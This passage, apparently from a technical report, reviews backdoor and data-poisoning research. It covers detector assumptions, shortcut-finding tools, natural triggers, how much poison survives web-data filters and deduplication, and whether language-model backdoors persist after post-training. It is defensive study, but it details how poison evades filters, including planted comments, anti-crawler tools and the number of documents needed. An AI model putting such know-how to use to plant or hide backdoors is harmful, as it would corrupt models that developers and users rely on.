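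If a detector finds nothing, the dataset is less likely to contain the kinds of poison it can detect. How much less likely depends on how often the detector catches them. Suppose a team believes there is a 1% chance that someone has planted a backdoor, and its detector raises an alarm for 90% of ordinary attacks and never for clean data. If any attack would be an ordinary one, a negative result lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 0.1%. If any attack would be adaptive, meaning designed to evade the detector, and the detector catches only 10% of those, the chance falls only to about 0.9%. The team can estimate the detection rate for ordinary attacks from its own tests, but it can never be sure of the rate for adaptive ones, because a new attack may differ from all the ones it tried. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every detector must rely on some assumption about the data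 or the attack. The verification record should therefore name that assumption, along with the triggers and amounts of poison the team tested.

A negative result also depends on the model used for the check. Qi and colleagues point out that a developer can clean a dataset with a small network and then train a larger one on what remains. If the small network does not learn the backdoor, most of these detectors have nothing to detect, and the larger network may still learn it. Repeating the check on the final model's activations reduces this risk but does not cover a backdoor inherited from an earlier network. These detectors also do not cover attacks on a single chosen image, such as gradient matching, because the poisoned images need not share a trigger.

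## Backdoors and accidental shortcuts compared

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A model that recognises stop signs by the trees behind them has learned an accidental shortcut, which comes from where people took the photographs. A model that reads any sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign has also learned a shortcut, which may be a backdoor planted by an attacker. Because backdoors and accidental shortcuts are similar, engineers who look for accidental shortcuts may also find backdoors. But a backdoor detector may not distinguish malicious patterns from accidental ones.

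### The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC

Researchers often call shortcut learning the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, documented an accidental shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. They compared a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of an image as a list of numbers. Both had excellent test accuracy on several classes, including horses.

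To find out what the classifiers relied on, the researchers divided each classifier's output for an image among the image's pixels:

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Here f(x) is the output for the class, such as "horse", and Rₚ is the share that comes from pixel *p*. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows these shares as colours. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, while pictures of other classes generally did not.

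Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely affected the network's. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". An attacker would trigger a backdoor the same way, although nobody had tampered with this dataset.

### Why training treats a tag and a trigger alike

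A simple model shows why training does not distinguish an accidental tag from a planted trigger. Suppose a logistic classifier for horses has one weight, *w*, for the presence of a mark in the corner. The label zᵢ is 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else, and pᵢ is the probability of "horse" that the model currently gives to image *i*. Each training step changes the weight by

Δw = η Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ)

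where η is a small constant and the sum covers the images with the mark. The formula contains only labels and predictions, so it makes no difference who added the mark or why. Updates in deep networks are more complicated, but they too depend only on the inputs, the labels and the current parameters.

The formula also shows that a model hardly learns to rely on a mark if it already recognises the horses by their shape, because each pᵢ is then close to 1 and the weight hardly grows. This may be why the neural network did not rely on the tag, since its developers had already trained it on other images. Attackers who put a trigger only on correctly labelled images have the same problem, so label-consistent attacks make those images harder to classify.

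### The argument that backdoors are ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other images with hats as cats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on the original ImageNet classify it as a tennis ball. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where antlers could lead a model to classify an image as a deer.

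Suppose two image datasets are identical, but the cats in one wear hats because an attacker pasted them on, while the cats in the other wear hats because their owners dressed them up. A detector that uses only the data must classify both datasets the same way, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm.

This argument rules out a universal detector, but it leaves room for useful ones. A developer of traffic-sign software knows that a sticker does not turn a stop sign into a speed limit, and can reject the label on that basis. The argument is a bigger problem for clean-label poison with realistic triggers, where neither the image nor the label is clearly wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions in existing defences, each of which can fail:

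| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples form separate groups in a network's features | An adaptive attack mixes the two groups |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | The attacker uses something larger but unremarkable, such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples do not help a model classify clean ones | The attacker uses clean-label poison, which can help |
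| The features needed for good accuracy appear in more samples than the attacker can poison | Accuracy depends on features that appear in only a few samples, as it often does in real datasets |

### Detecting the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they use a model's *margin* on an image, which is its score for the image's label minus its highest score for any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with a certain feature when exactly *k* images in the training set have that feature, not counting the image being scored. The strength of the feature is

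s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" have an average margin of −4 when no training images have stickers and +6 when 100 do. Each stickered training image then adds an average of 0.1 to the margin. One more training image with grass would change the margin on grassy images much less.

The assumption is only that the trigger is stronger than other features that appear in the same number of images. The argument for it is that a working backdoor must raise the margin from low to high, so the trigger's strength must be large for some value of *k*. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use that feature as a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for ranking the planted trigger above it.

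The detection method has five steps:

1. The developer trains 100,000 models, each on a random half of the dataset, and records every image's margin under the models that did not train on it.
2. For each image, software fits a set of weights that predict its margin from which other images were in the training set. A large weight means that including the other image helps.
3. Software looks for a group of images that help one another much more than the rest of the dataset helps them. Stickered images form such a group because each one teaches the model the same link between sticker and label.
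4. An exact search would take too long, so the software starts from a random group and swaps images as long as this improves the result. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scores each image by how often it ends up in the group.
5. The developer removes the images with the highest scores, usually the top 10%, and trains a new model on the rest.

In step 3, the software estimates the strength of a group *G* as follows:

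strength of G ≈ average over images in G of (mean weight from other members − mean weight from non-members)

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the group with the highest value is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than any other feature and the weights predict the margins accurately enough.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 in eight settings and compared it with other defences. One of these, ISPL, assumes that poisoned samples do not help a model classify clean ones. The table gives accuracy on triggered images for four of the settings. A high value means that the backdoor no longer works.

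| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label, images made harder to classify | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, images otherwise unaltered | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method kept accuracy on triggered images above 83% in all eight settings. ISPL did slightly better in six of them but much worse in the last one in the table. The new method was therefore the most consistent, but its accuracy on clean images was about 1.6 to 3.3 points lower than without a defence. The method also removes many clean images. At a poison rate of 1.5%, only 750 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images it removes are clean.

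Training 100,000 models also takes far more computation than other detectors require. Even at one minute per model, it would take one processor more than two months.

### When the strongest-feature assumption fails

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption by calculating how well the trigger's estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.97 or higher in seven of the eight settings. In the dirty-label setting with a 5% poison rate, it was only 0.609, so the assumption at first failed there.

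The dataset contained too many poisoned images for the test to work. A random half of it included about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images, enough for a model to learn the backdoor completely. Adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. When the researchers trained the models on 30% of the data instead, with about 750 poisoned images, the AUROC rose to 0.993.

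This failure exposes a gap in the justification for the assumption. A successful backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned images, but the detector measures strength near only one number. A developer who doesn't know how much poison to expect would have to try several subset sizes and train another large set of models for each. Too little poison could cause a similar problem, because models that train on only half of it might not learn the backdoor. The lowest poison rate Khaddaj and colleagues used in their detection experiments was 1.5%.

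The practical search was also less accurate than the test of the assumption. Its scores had AUROCs of 0.744 and 0.802 in two of the dirty-label settings, but removing the top-scoring images still disabled both backdoors.

A dataset without poison also has a strongest feature, so the method would still flag 10% of its images, starting with those that depend most on one another. A reviewer should therefore look at the flagged images before anyone deletes them.

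### Spare capacity in the model

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study which learning problems allow a backdoor. They define *memorization capacity* as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any combination while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

Suppose the bottom left pixel is black (0) in every ordinary image of a road sign. A linear classifier's weight for that pixel always multiplies zero, so ordinary images do not determine the weight. An attacker can set it by adding stop signs with a white corner pixel and labelling them "speed limit". More generally, if images have *d* values but ordinary ones vary in only *s* independent directions, a linear classifier's capacity for backdoors is at least *d* − *s*. A small colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If ordinary images varied in only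 1,000 directions, an attacker could in theory plant 2,072 separate backdoors at once.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity for the available triggers is at least 1, and impossible if it is 0. The number of poisoned samples that guarantees success does not depend on the amount of clean data, which agrees with the experiments on language models. Capacity is zero in one case they describe, where a certain type of linear classifier learns from data that fill a region with no gaps or unused directions. A developer could approach this case by adding correctly labelled signs with random corner pixels, but this protects only against the triggers the added images cover.

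The theory covers two-class problems in which some model classifies everything correctly and training finds a model with no errors on the training set. Deep networks have so many parameters that they probably have spare capacity, but the theory gives no practical way to measure it.

Poison can also be easier to detect if the developer knows every trigger the attacker might use. The developer trains a model to give each sample's labelled answer whichever of these triggers is present. With enough poison, no model can do this, because the poisoned samples contradict the clean ones, so the training error stays high. In a trial with handwritten digits, this error rose with the share of poison.

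### Triggers that nobody planted

Models trained on clean data also have patterns that work like triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models from public sources for *natural backdoors*, which they define as fixed changes that make a model misclassify most inputs while a person would still recognise the original class. They found 315, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a film-review classifier's result for 90% of the test samples.

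The total of 315 depends on a broad definition, because Tao and colleagues counted a trigger if it was no larger than a planted one of the same kind, and some planted triggers are large. One kind mixes in part of an image from another class, and the researchers find its success rate of almost 100% unsurprising. They also used the models to search for the triggers, so an attacker would need similar access.

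The triggers also worked on other models, which is stronger evidence that these weaknesses come from the data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three models and tested them on models with different architectures trained on the same data. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of the images. The researchers suspect that all the models had learned similar accidental shortcuts from the dataset.

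Defences designed for planted backdoors did poorly on natural ones. The best of three existing scanners, which search a model for a small pattern that changes its answers, found 65 of them. Activation clustering could not detect inputs with natural triggers, possibly because these triggers use features that the model also relies on for ordinary images. Retraining an image classifier with automatically generated patches was more effective, reducing the success rate of patch triggers from 95.0% to 26.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.1% to 91.0%.

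*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) calls everyday objects that already appear in photographs "natural". An attacker can turn such an object into a trigger by changing only the labels. For example, relabelling every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" makes the pencil a trigger. The researchers recorded which objects appear together in large public datasets, then looked for those that often appear with many others, such as jeans, wheels and chairs.

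The resulting backdoors worked on 68% of triggered images in sets of about ten classes from Open Images, a collection in which people have labelled several objects per picture. Accuracy on clean images fell from 79% to 72%. The attack poisoned a fifth of the training data, with at least 50 relabelled images per class, and a reviewer would see that the labels were wrong. Even so, activation clustering found only 9.7% of the poison. Spectral signatures found 65%, but deleting the flagged images and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

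### Using shortcut tools to find backdoors

Some safety engineers already check for shortcuts. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists checks of feature selection, saliency maps and interpretable inner features among its training measures. These checks are in an informative annex, so they are suggestions, not requirements.

A saliency map can show a trigger only if the image contains it. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested seven saliency methods on 36 backdoored models with triggers of different colours, shapes, textures, locations and sizes. Six of the methods failed to highlight the whole trigger even when it was in the image. A partial highlight could still alert a reviewer, but an unknown shortcut is harder to find. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three types of explanation,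 including saliency maps. None was effective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The saliency methods also raised false alarms on models that did not use a shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

Comparing many saliency maps can reveal more than inspecting them one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, which groups images with similar heatmaps. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups by what the classifier relied on: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright pictures, or the tag in wide pictures. It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network took square images, so software had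 filled in the edges. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane.

To find a backdoor with SpRAy, a developer should run it on the training images, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, the 52 stickered images would make up about 4% of the speed-limit class, a much smaller group than the tagged horses, and could be harder to find. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), SpRAy clearly separated images with an artificial colour cue from the others when the model had learned the cue. But it did not reveal the cue in images of the digit 8, even though the model often misread coloured 8s. SpRAy also cannot reveal the trigger in a FLIP attack, because the training images do not contain it.

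An attacker who controls both the training process and the data can also interfere with explanations of the model's predictions. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2020) created a backdoor that changes the saliency map when the trigger is present.

For text, developers can search for shortcuts by counting words. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a filter based on how often each word occurs with each label. A standard way to score this is

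z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where *n* is the number of texts that contain the word, *p* is the share of them with a certain label, and p₀ is that label's share of the whole dataset. If half of all reviews are positive but 98 of the 100 that contain an odd word are, the score is 9.6. A word unrelated to the label would rarely score above 3. The filter found most of the poisoned samples across a range of attacks and did better than several other methods. However, a word such as "excellent" could also score highly, so a high score alone does not show that a word is a trigger.

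More recent tools can find accidental shortcuts without a list of what to look for. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches a model's inner features for them, then retrains the model to stop using them. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a tool for *slice discovery*, finding groups of images that a model handles badly for a shared reason. The tool needs only the model's output probabilities and describes the likely cause in words. Its developers warn that a cue affecting few images can disappear in an average, so they also collect descriptions of individual images. A trigger in 0.1% of the training data would be an extreme case.

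According to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, only a few studies have treated backdoor poisoning as a problem of accidental correlation. The survey suggests adapting the tools used for each problem to the other. A newer example, for language models, is *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which uses a sparse autoencoder to break down a model's inner activity into many separate features and find those associated with backdoor behaviour. The evaluation used 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without it for each behaviour. This tests whether the features respond when someone uses the trigger, which is easier than finding an unknown trigger beforehand.

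### Why ordinary test data reveals only one of them

An accidental shortcut usually also appears in the test data, so engineers can measure its effect. Suppose a test set has 300 horse pictures, 60 of them with the source tag. A classifier recognises 57 of the tagged horses and 168 of the 240 untagged ones. Its accuracy on horses is 75% overall, but 95% with the tag and 70% without it. An engineer could find this gap by comparing the two groups or by testing the classifier on horse pictures from another source. If no test image has a yellow sticker, neither approach would reveal a backdoor that depends on one.

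Attackers have good reason to choose a trigger that is missing from ordinary data. Wenger and colleagues excluded objects such as human hands as triggers because they might activate a backdoor by accident. If one in a thousand real road signs had the attacker's sticker, a test set of 10,400 images would include about ten such signs, and an engineer who looked at the errors together might notice the stickers.

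Developers can also create the missing test images. In *invariance testing*, they change something that should not affect the model's answer and check whether the answer changes. For a traffic-sign model, they could add stickers of different colours and shapes to stop signs. A repeated shift in the same direction, such as the model classifying many different stop signs as speed-limit signs, is a warning. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) lists invariance testing as a possible defence against an attack that exploits a bias already in the model instead of planting a new one. The test works in the same way for accidental and planted shortcuts, but it covers only the changes that the developer thinks to try.

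A pattern that works like a trigger may not have been planted, even if a test or scanner flags it, since Tao and colleagues found such patterns in every clean model they examined. The next step is to search the training images for the pattern. Finding it in 52 images with the same wrong label, all from one supplier, would strongly suggest poisoning. If no images contained it, an accidental weakness would be more likely, although this would not rule out an attack through labels alone or a backdoor inherited from an earlier network. The developer needs to correct the model in either case, but evidence of poisoning is also a reason to check everything else the supplier provided.

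## Filtering and deduplication of web-scale training data

A developer who finds one poisoned traffic-sign image can check everything else from the same supplier, but the text for a large language model comes from millions of websites, and people can read only a tiny sample of it. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters designed to remove spam, broken pages and repetition. These filters also remove some poison, mostly the kind that resembles those defects.

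### What each stage of the pipeline removes

Many open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software extracts the main text of each page and then filters it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical order in which the software identifies the language, applies rules about the form of the text, and then removes near-duplicates. Many pipelines also use a list of banned web addresses and a classifier that scores the quality of the writing. For captioned images, developers can compare each picture with its caption.

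The last two columns of this table are inferences from what each stage measures.

| Stage | What it examines | Poison it would probably remove | Poison it would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source blocklist | The page's web address | Pages on sites already known to serve poison | Pages on any other site |
| Language filter | The likely language of the whole document | Documents made up mostly of random characters | Fluent text with an odd phrase in it |
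| Heuristic rules | Length, symbols, repetition and common words | Long stretches of gibberish | Ordinary prose that makes false claims |
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to examples of good text | Crude or incoherent writing | Clear explanations that are wrong |
| Deduplication | Overlap with other documents | Copies of one poisoned page | Different pages that share only a trigger |
| Image–text similarity | How well a caption fits its picture | Captions that name the wrong object | Accurate captions on altered pictures |

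A blocklist excludes only addresses that someone has already identified as bad. The blocklist in the *FLUX* pipeline (2026) covers sites associated with adult content. Developers could add sites that deliberately serve poisoned data, but these are hard to find. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, while Poison Fountain serves text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors.

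Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. It also stored 4,353 from two sites that Iocaine's developer runs and that none of the Reddit posts in the study disclosed. A blocklist compiled from those posts would have covered about 11% of these documents. Website owners can also serve Poison Fountain's output from their own domains, so blocking the tool's address does not block all of its output.

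Language filters and heuristic rules mostly measure averages over a document. *FLUX* keeps a document in its English collection if a classifier gives at least a 65% probability that it is in English. It then checks features such as the share of common words, unclosed brackets and length. A page of random characters would fail these tests, but a short trigger in a page of normal prose would hardly change the averages. Even incoherent text can pass if its word statistics are normal. Nepenthes generates each word from the ones before it, using patterns learned from real prose, so its pages contain normal words in normal proportions.

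A quality classifier scores how closely a document resembles examples of good text. According to *FLUX*, the classifier for DCLM, an open dataset, was trained on OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and ELI5, a collection of simple explanations. Filtering with such a classifier can increase the share of unwanted text if that text has the preferred style. *Gaperon* (2025) tested this with benchmark questions, which developers try to exclude from training data because a model that has seen them gets misleadingly high scores. Keeping only the 5% of documents that the DCLM classifier rated highest made these questions about 20 times as common, so the filter must have kept nearly all of them.

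Much of Poison Fountain's text looks like technical documentation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the same classifier scored 42.6% of this text above DCLM's threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. If a developer used no other filter, the ratio of this poison to those pages would rise almost fourfold.

### Near-duplicate detection with MinHash

The web contains many copies of the same text, and training on them wastes computing power. Deduplication software usually looks for near-copies, because a copied article may have a new headline or a different date. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, and defines the similarity *s* of two documents as

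s = sequences in both documents / distinct sequences in either document

Comparing every pair directly would take too long. A collection of 260 million documents has about 34 million billion pairs. MinHash avoids this in four steps:

1. A hash function gives every word sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The software records the smallest number in each document.
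2. It repeats this with many different hash functions, so each document ends up with a list of smallest numbers.
3. It divides the list into *b* bands of *r* numbers each.
4. If two documents have identical numbers throughout at least one band, the software treats them as duplicates and keeps only one.

For any one hash function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly *s*. Each sequence found in either document is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents agree only if that sequence is in both. A whole band therefore matches with probability sʳ, and at least one of the *b* bands matches with probability

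1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

*r* and *b* determine how sharply the method separates copies from other documents. The table compares a setting that uses 9,000 numbers per document with one that uses 112 and takes less computation.

| Similarity | Chance of a match, r = 20 and b = 450 | Chance of a match, r = 8 and b = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 92% |
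| 0.9 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Because deduplication removes copies, an attacker who posts the same poisoned page a thousand times gains little, but poisoned pages do not have to resemble each other. Suppose the attacker adds the same 37-word comment to two unrelated web pages of 1,000 words each. The pages then share the comment's 33 five-word sequences but contain about 2,000 others between them. Their Jaccard similarity is about 0.016, so MinHash has practically no chance of matching them.

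Deduplication had an uneven effect on the pages that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in Common Crawl. One blogger's home-made maze reused a few texts under many addresses, so its 179 captured pages contained only 55 distinct documents. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain generate different text for each address or request, so their 525 captured pages contained 509 distinct documents.

Deduplication could also remove a clean document and keep a poisoned one. If an attacker copies a 1,000-word article and replaces one 20-word sentence with a false claim, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.95. The software will almost certainly match them, but the similarity score doesn't show which is the original.

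Copies can also survive if the software compares only part of the collection at a time. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a set of Portuguese language models, deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately, so a page captured in ten snapshots could appear ten times in the training data.

### How much poison survives real pipelines

Most experiments add poison directly to the training data, so they do not show how much of it would have got through the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured this for poison in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in pages from Common Crawl, without posting anything online, and then ran the altered pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset. The poison consisted of short questions and answers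 that averaged 37.5 words.

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a recognisable comment section | 3.4% of 181,857 pages |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the heuristic rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| The page passes deduplication | No further loss |

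Multiplying these shares gives an overall survival rate of 0.13%. The three filters alone let 5.5% through, so an attacker must plant about 18 times as many comments to get past them. This is a considerable obstacle, but whether a poisoned comment survives the filters depends mainly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues conclude that the poisoned comments did not significantly change how the filters rated a page.

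At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their 0.13% estimate may be too high, because some sites with visible comments block automated posts. It is also unclear whether 250 comments would be enough, because the experiments behind that number used whole poisoned documents many times longer than these comments.

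The way web pages are collected already excludes some poison. Graf and colleagues considered automatically placed advertisements, which let outsiders put text on other people's pages. Common Crawl stores each page before its scripts run, when the advertisement slots are still empty, so none of this text gets into the data.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but left about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions, presumably because a faithful paraphrase repeats the claim.

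Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran text produced by the three anti-AI tools through reproductions of three open text pipelines. The table shows how much of each kind of text remained afterward.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
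| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived the FineWeb and C4 pipelines more often than ordinary web pages did, partly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. DCLM removed nearly all of the Poison Fountain text, but also nearly all of the genuine documentation. Most of the Poison Fountain removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical writing often breaks. Relaxing the rule to keep more documentation would also let in more of the poisoned text.

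Small changes in format can affect filtering more than content does. The researchers built their own maze pages and filled them with meaningless generated text. The FineWeb pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages, but only 16.4% after the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

The filters for computer code were even less selective. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a programming model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Three people checked a sample of 164 poisoned files and found defects in 66.5% of them, such as logic that did the opposite of what was intended. Among the files that passed the filters, 65.2% had defects. This test assumes that someone has uploaded the code to a public site from which developers collect it.

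The same study also tested poison from three published attacks, one each on a text classifier, a code-completion model and a chat model. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. The classifier attack, which used a rare word as its trigger, was slightly easier to remove with a filter based on *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. But the published pipelines leave out that filter, and it would not help against Poison Fountain, whose text was more predictable than FineWeb's.

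Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a released dataset, and found one page generated by Nepenthes. The language filter had given it a 98.5% probability of being English, although the text was nonsense. One page is unlikely to affect a model, but it shows that deliberately generated text can pass through the whole process. Neither this study nor the one by Graf and colleagues tested a commercial developer's private filters, which may be stricter.

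### A constant number of documents and limits set as percentages

The less poison an attack needs, the more it matters if some survives filtering and deduplication. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the largest experiments so far on how much is needed during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from organisations including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models in four sizes. They trained models of every size on about 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount.

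Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at every model size.

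The extra clean text did not protect larger models, possibly because they learn more from each example. The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share in smaller experiments with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned an existing chat model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean samples.

This is a problem for any quality requirement that limits defects to a percentage. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. If a developer allows at most 0.001% of the training tokens to come from defective documents, a dataset of 42 billion tokens or more could include all 250 and still meet the requirement, provided it had no other defective documents.

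| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The limit rules out the attack on the two smaller models but allows six times the poison needed to attack the largest. A percentage limit is reasonable for scattered accidental errors, because more clean data can outweigh them. For backdoors, the developer would need to limit the number of poisoned documents and keep that limit fixed as the dataset grew.

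Such a limit is hard to verify. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains about 260 million documents. A reviewer would have to read about 3 million randomly chosen ones for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. The developer can instead measure what share of known poisoned test documents a filter removes. If it removes 99%, an attacker has to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 through.

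The finding may not apply to every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack whose success depended on the share of poisoned samples. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 samples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. That share, 40%, is far higher than an attacker could achieve in a web crawl.

Souly and colleagues also note that they tested only a few simple behaviours, and that more complex ones, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in a particular situation, might require more poisoned data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

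### Whether poison survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model on example conversations and then often on pairs of better and worse answers. This post-training could overwrite what the model learned from poisoned data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied both kinds of post-training.

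| Attack | What the poison teaches | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish after the trigger | Persists, with gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat the preceding prompt, which may be confidential, after the trigger | Persists, and in models above 1 billion parameters reveals more than a hand-written attack on a clean model |
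| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product or false fact over another, without a trigger | Persists |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests after the trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The poison consisted of imitation conversations. The attacker did not know the format that the developer would use in post-training, but the attacks on confidential prompts and beliefs still worked. The jailbreaking trigger often made the model's answers incoherent but did not make them less safe. The models had been trained on only about 5% of the text in a full training run, so they may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

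Denial of service also persisted when 0.001% of tokens, or about a million, were poisoned. That is more than twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but the experiments with those documents did not include post-training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect the poison for context extraction and belief manipulation to pass most filters, because it is fluent English without the usual signs of a damaged page. They suggest that a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish and a toxicity filter some of the jailbreaking examples. But filters do not always cover every source. For example, the developers of OLMo, an open language model, did not apply a toxicity filter to Wikipedia.

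Graf and colleagues found that poisoned opinions faded more during post-training than Zhang, Rando and colleagues had reported. They trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, at the same poison rate of 0.1%. Before post-training, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training on example conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The largest model therefore kept 14% of the effect, while a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40%. The study used only three pairs of companies, and its post-training data differed from that of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, which may explain some of the disagreement.

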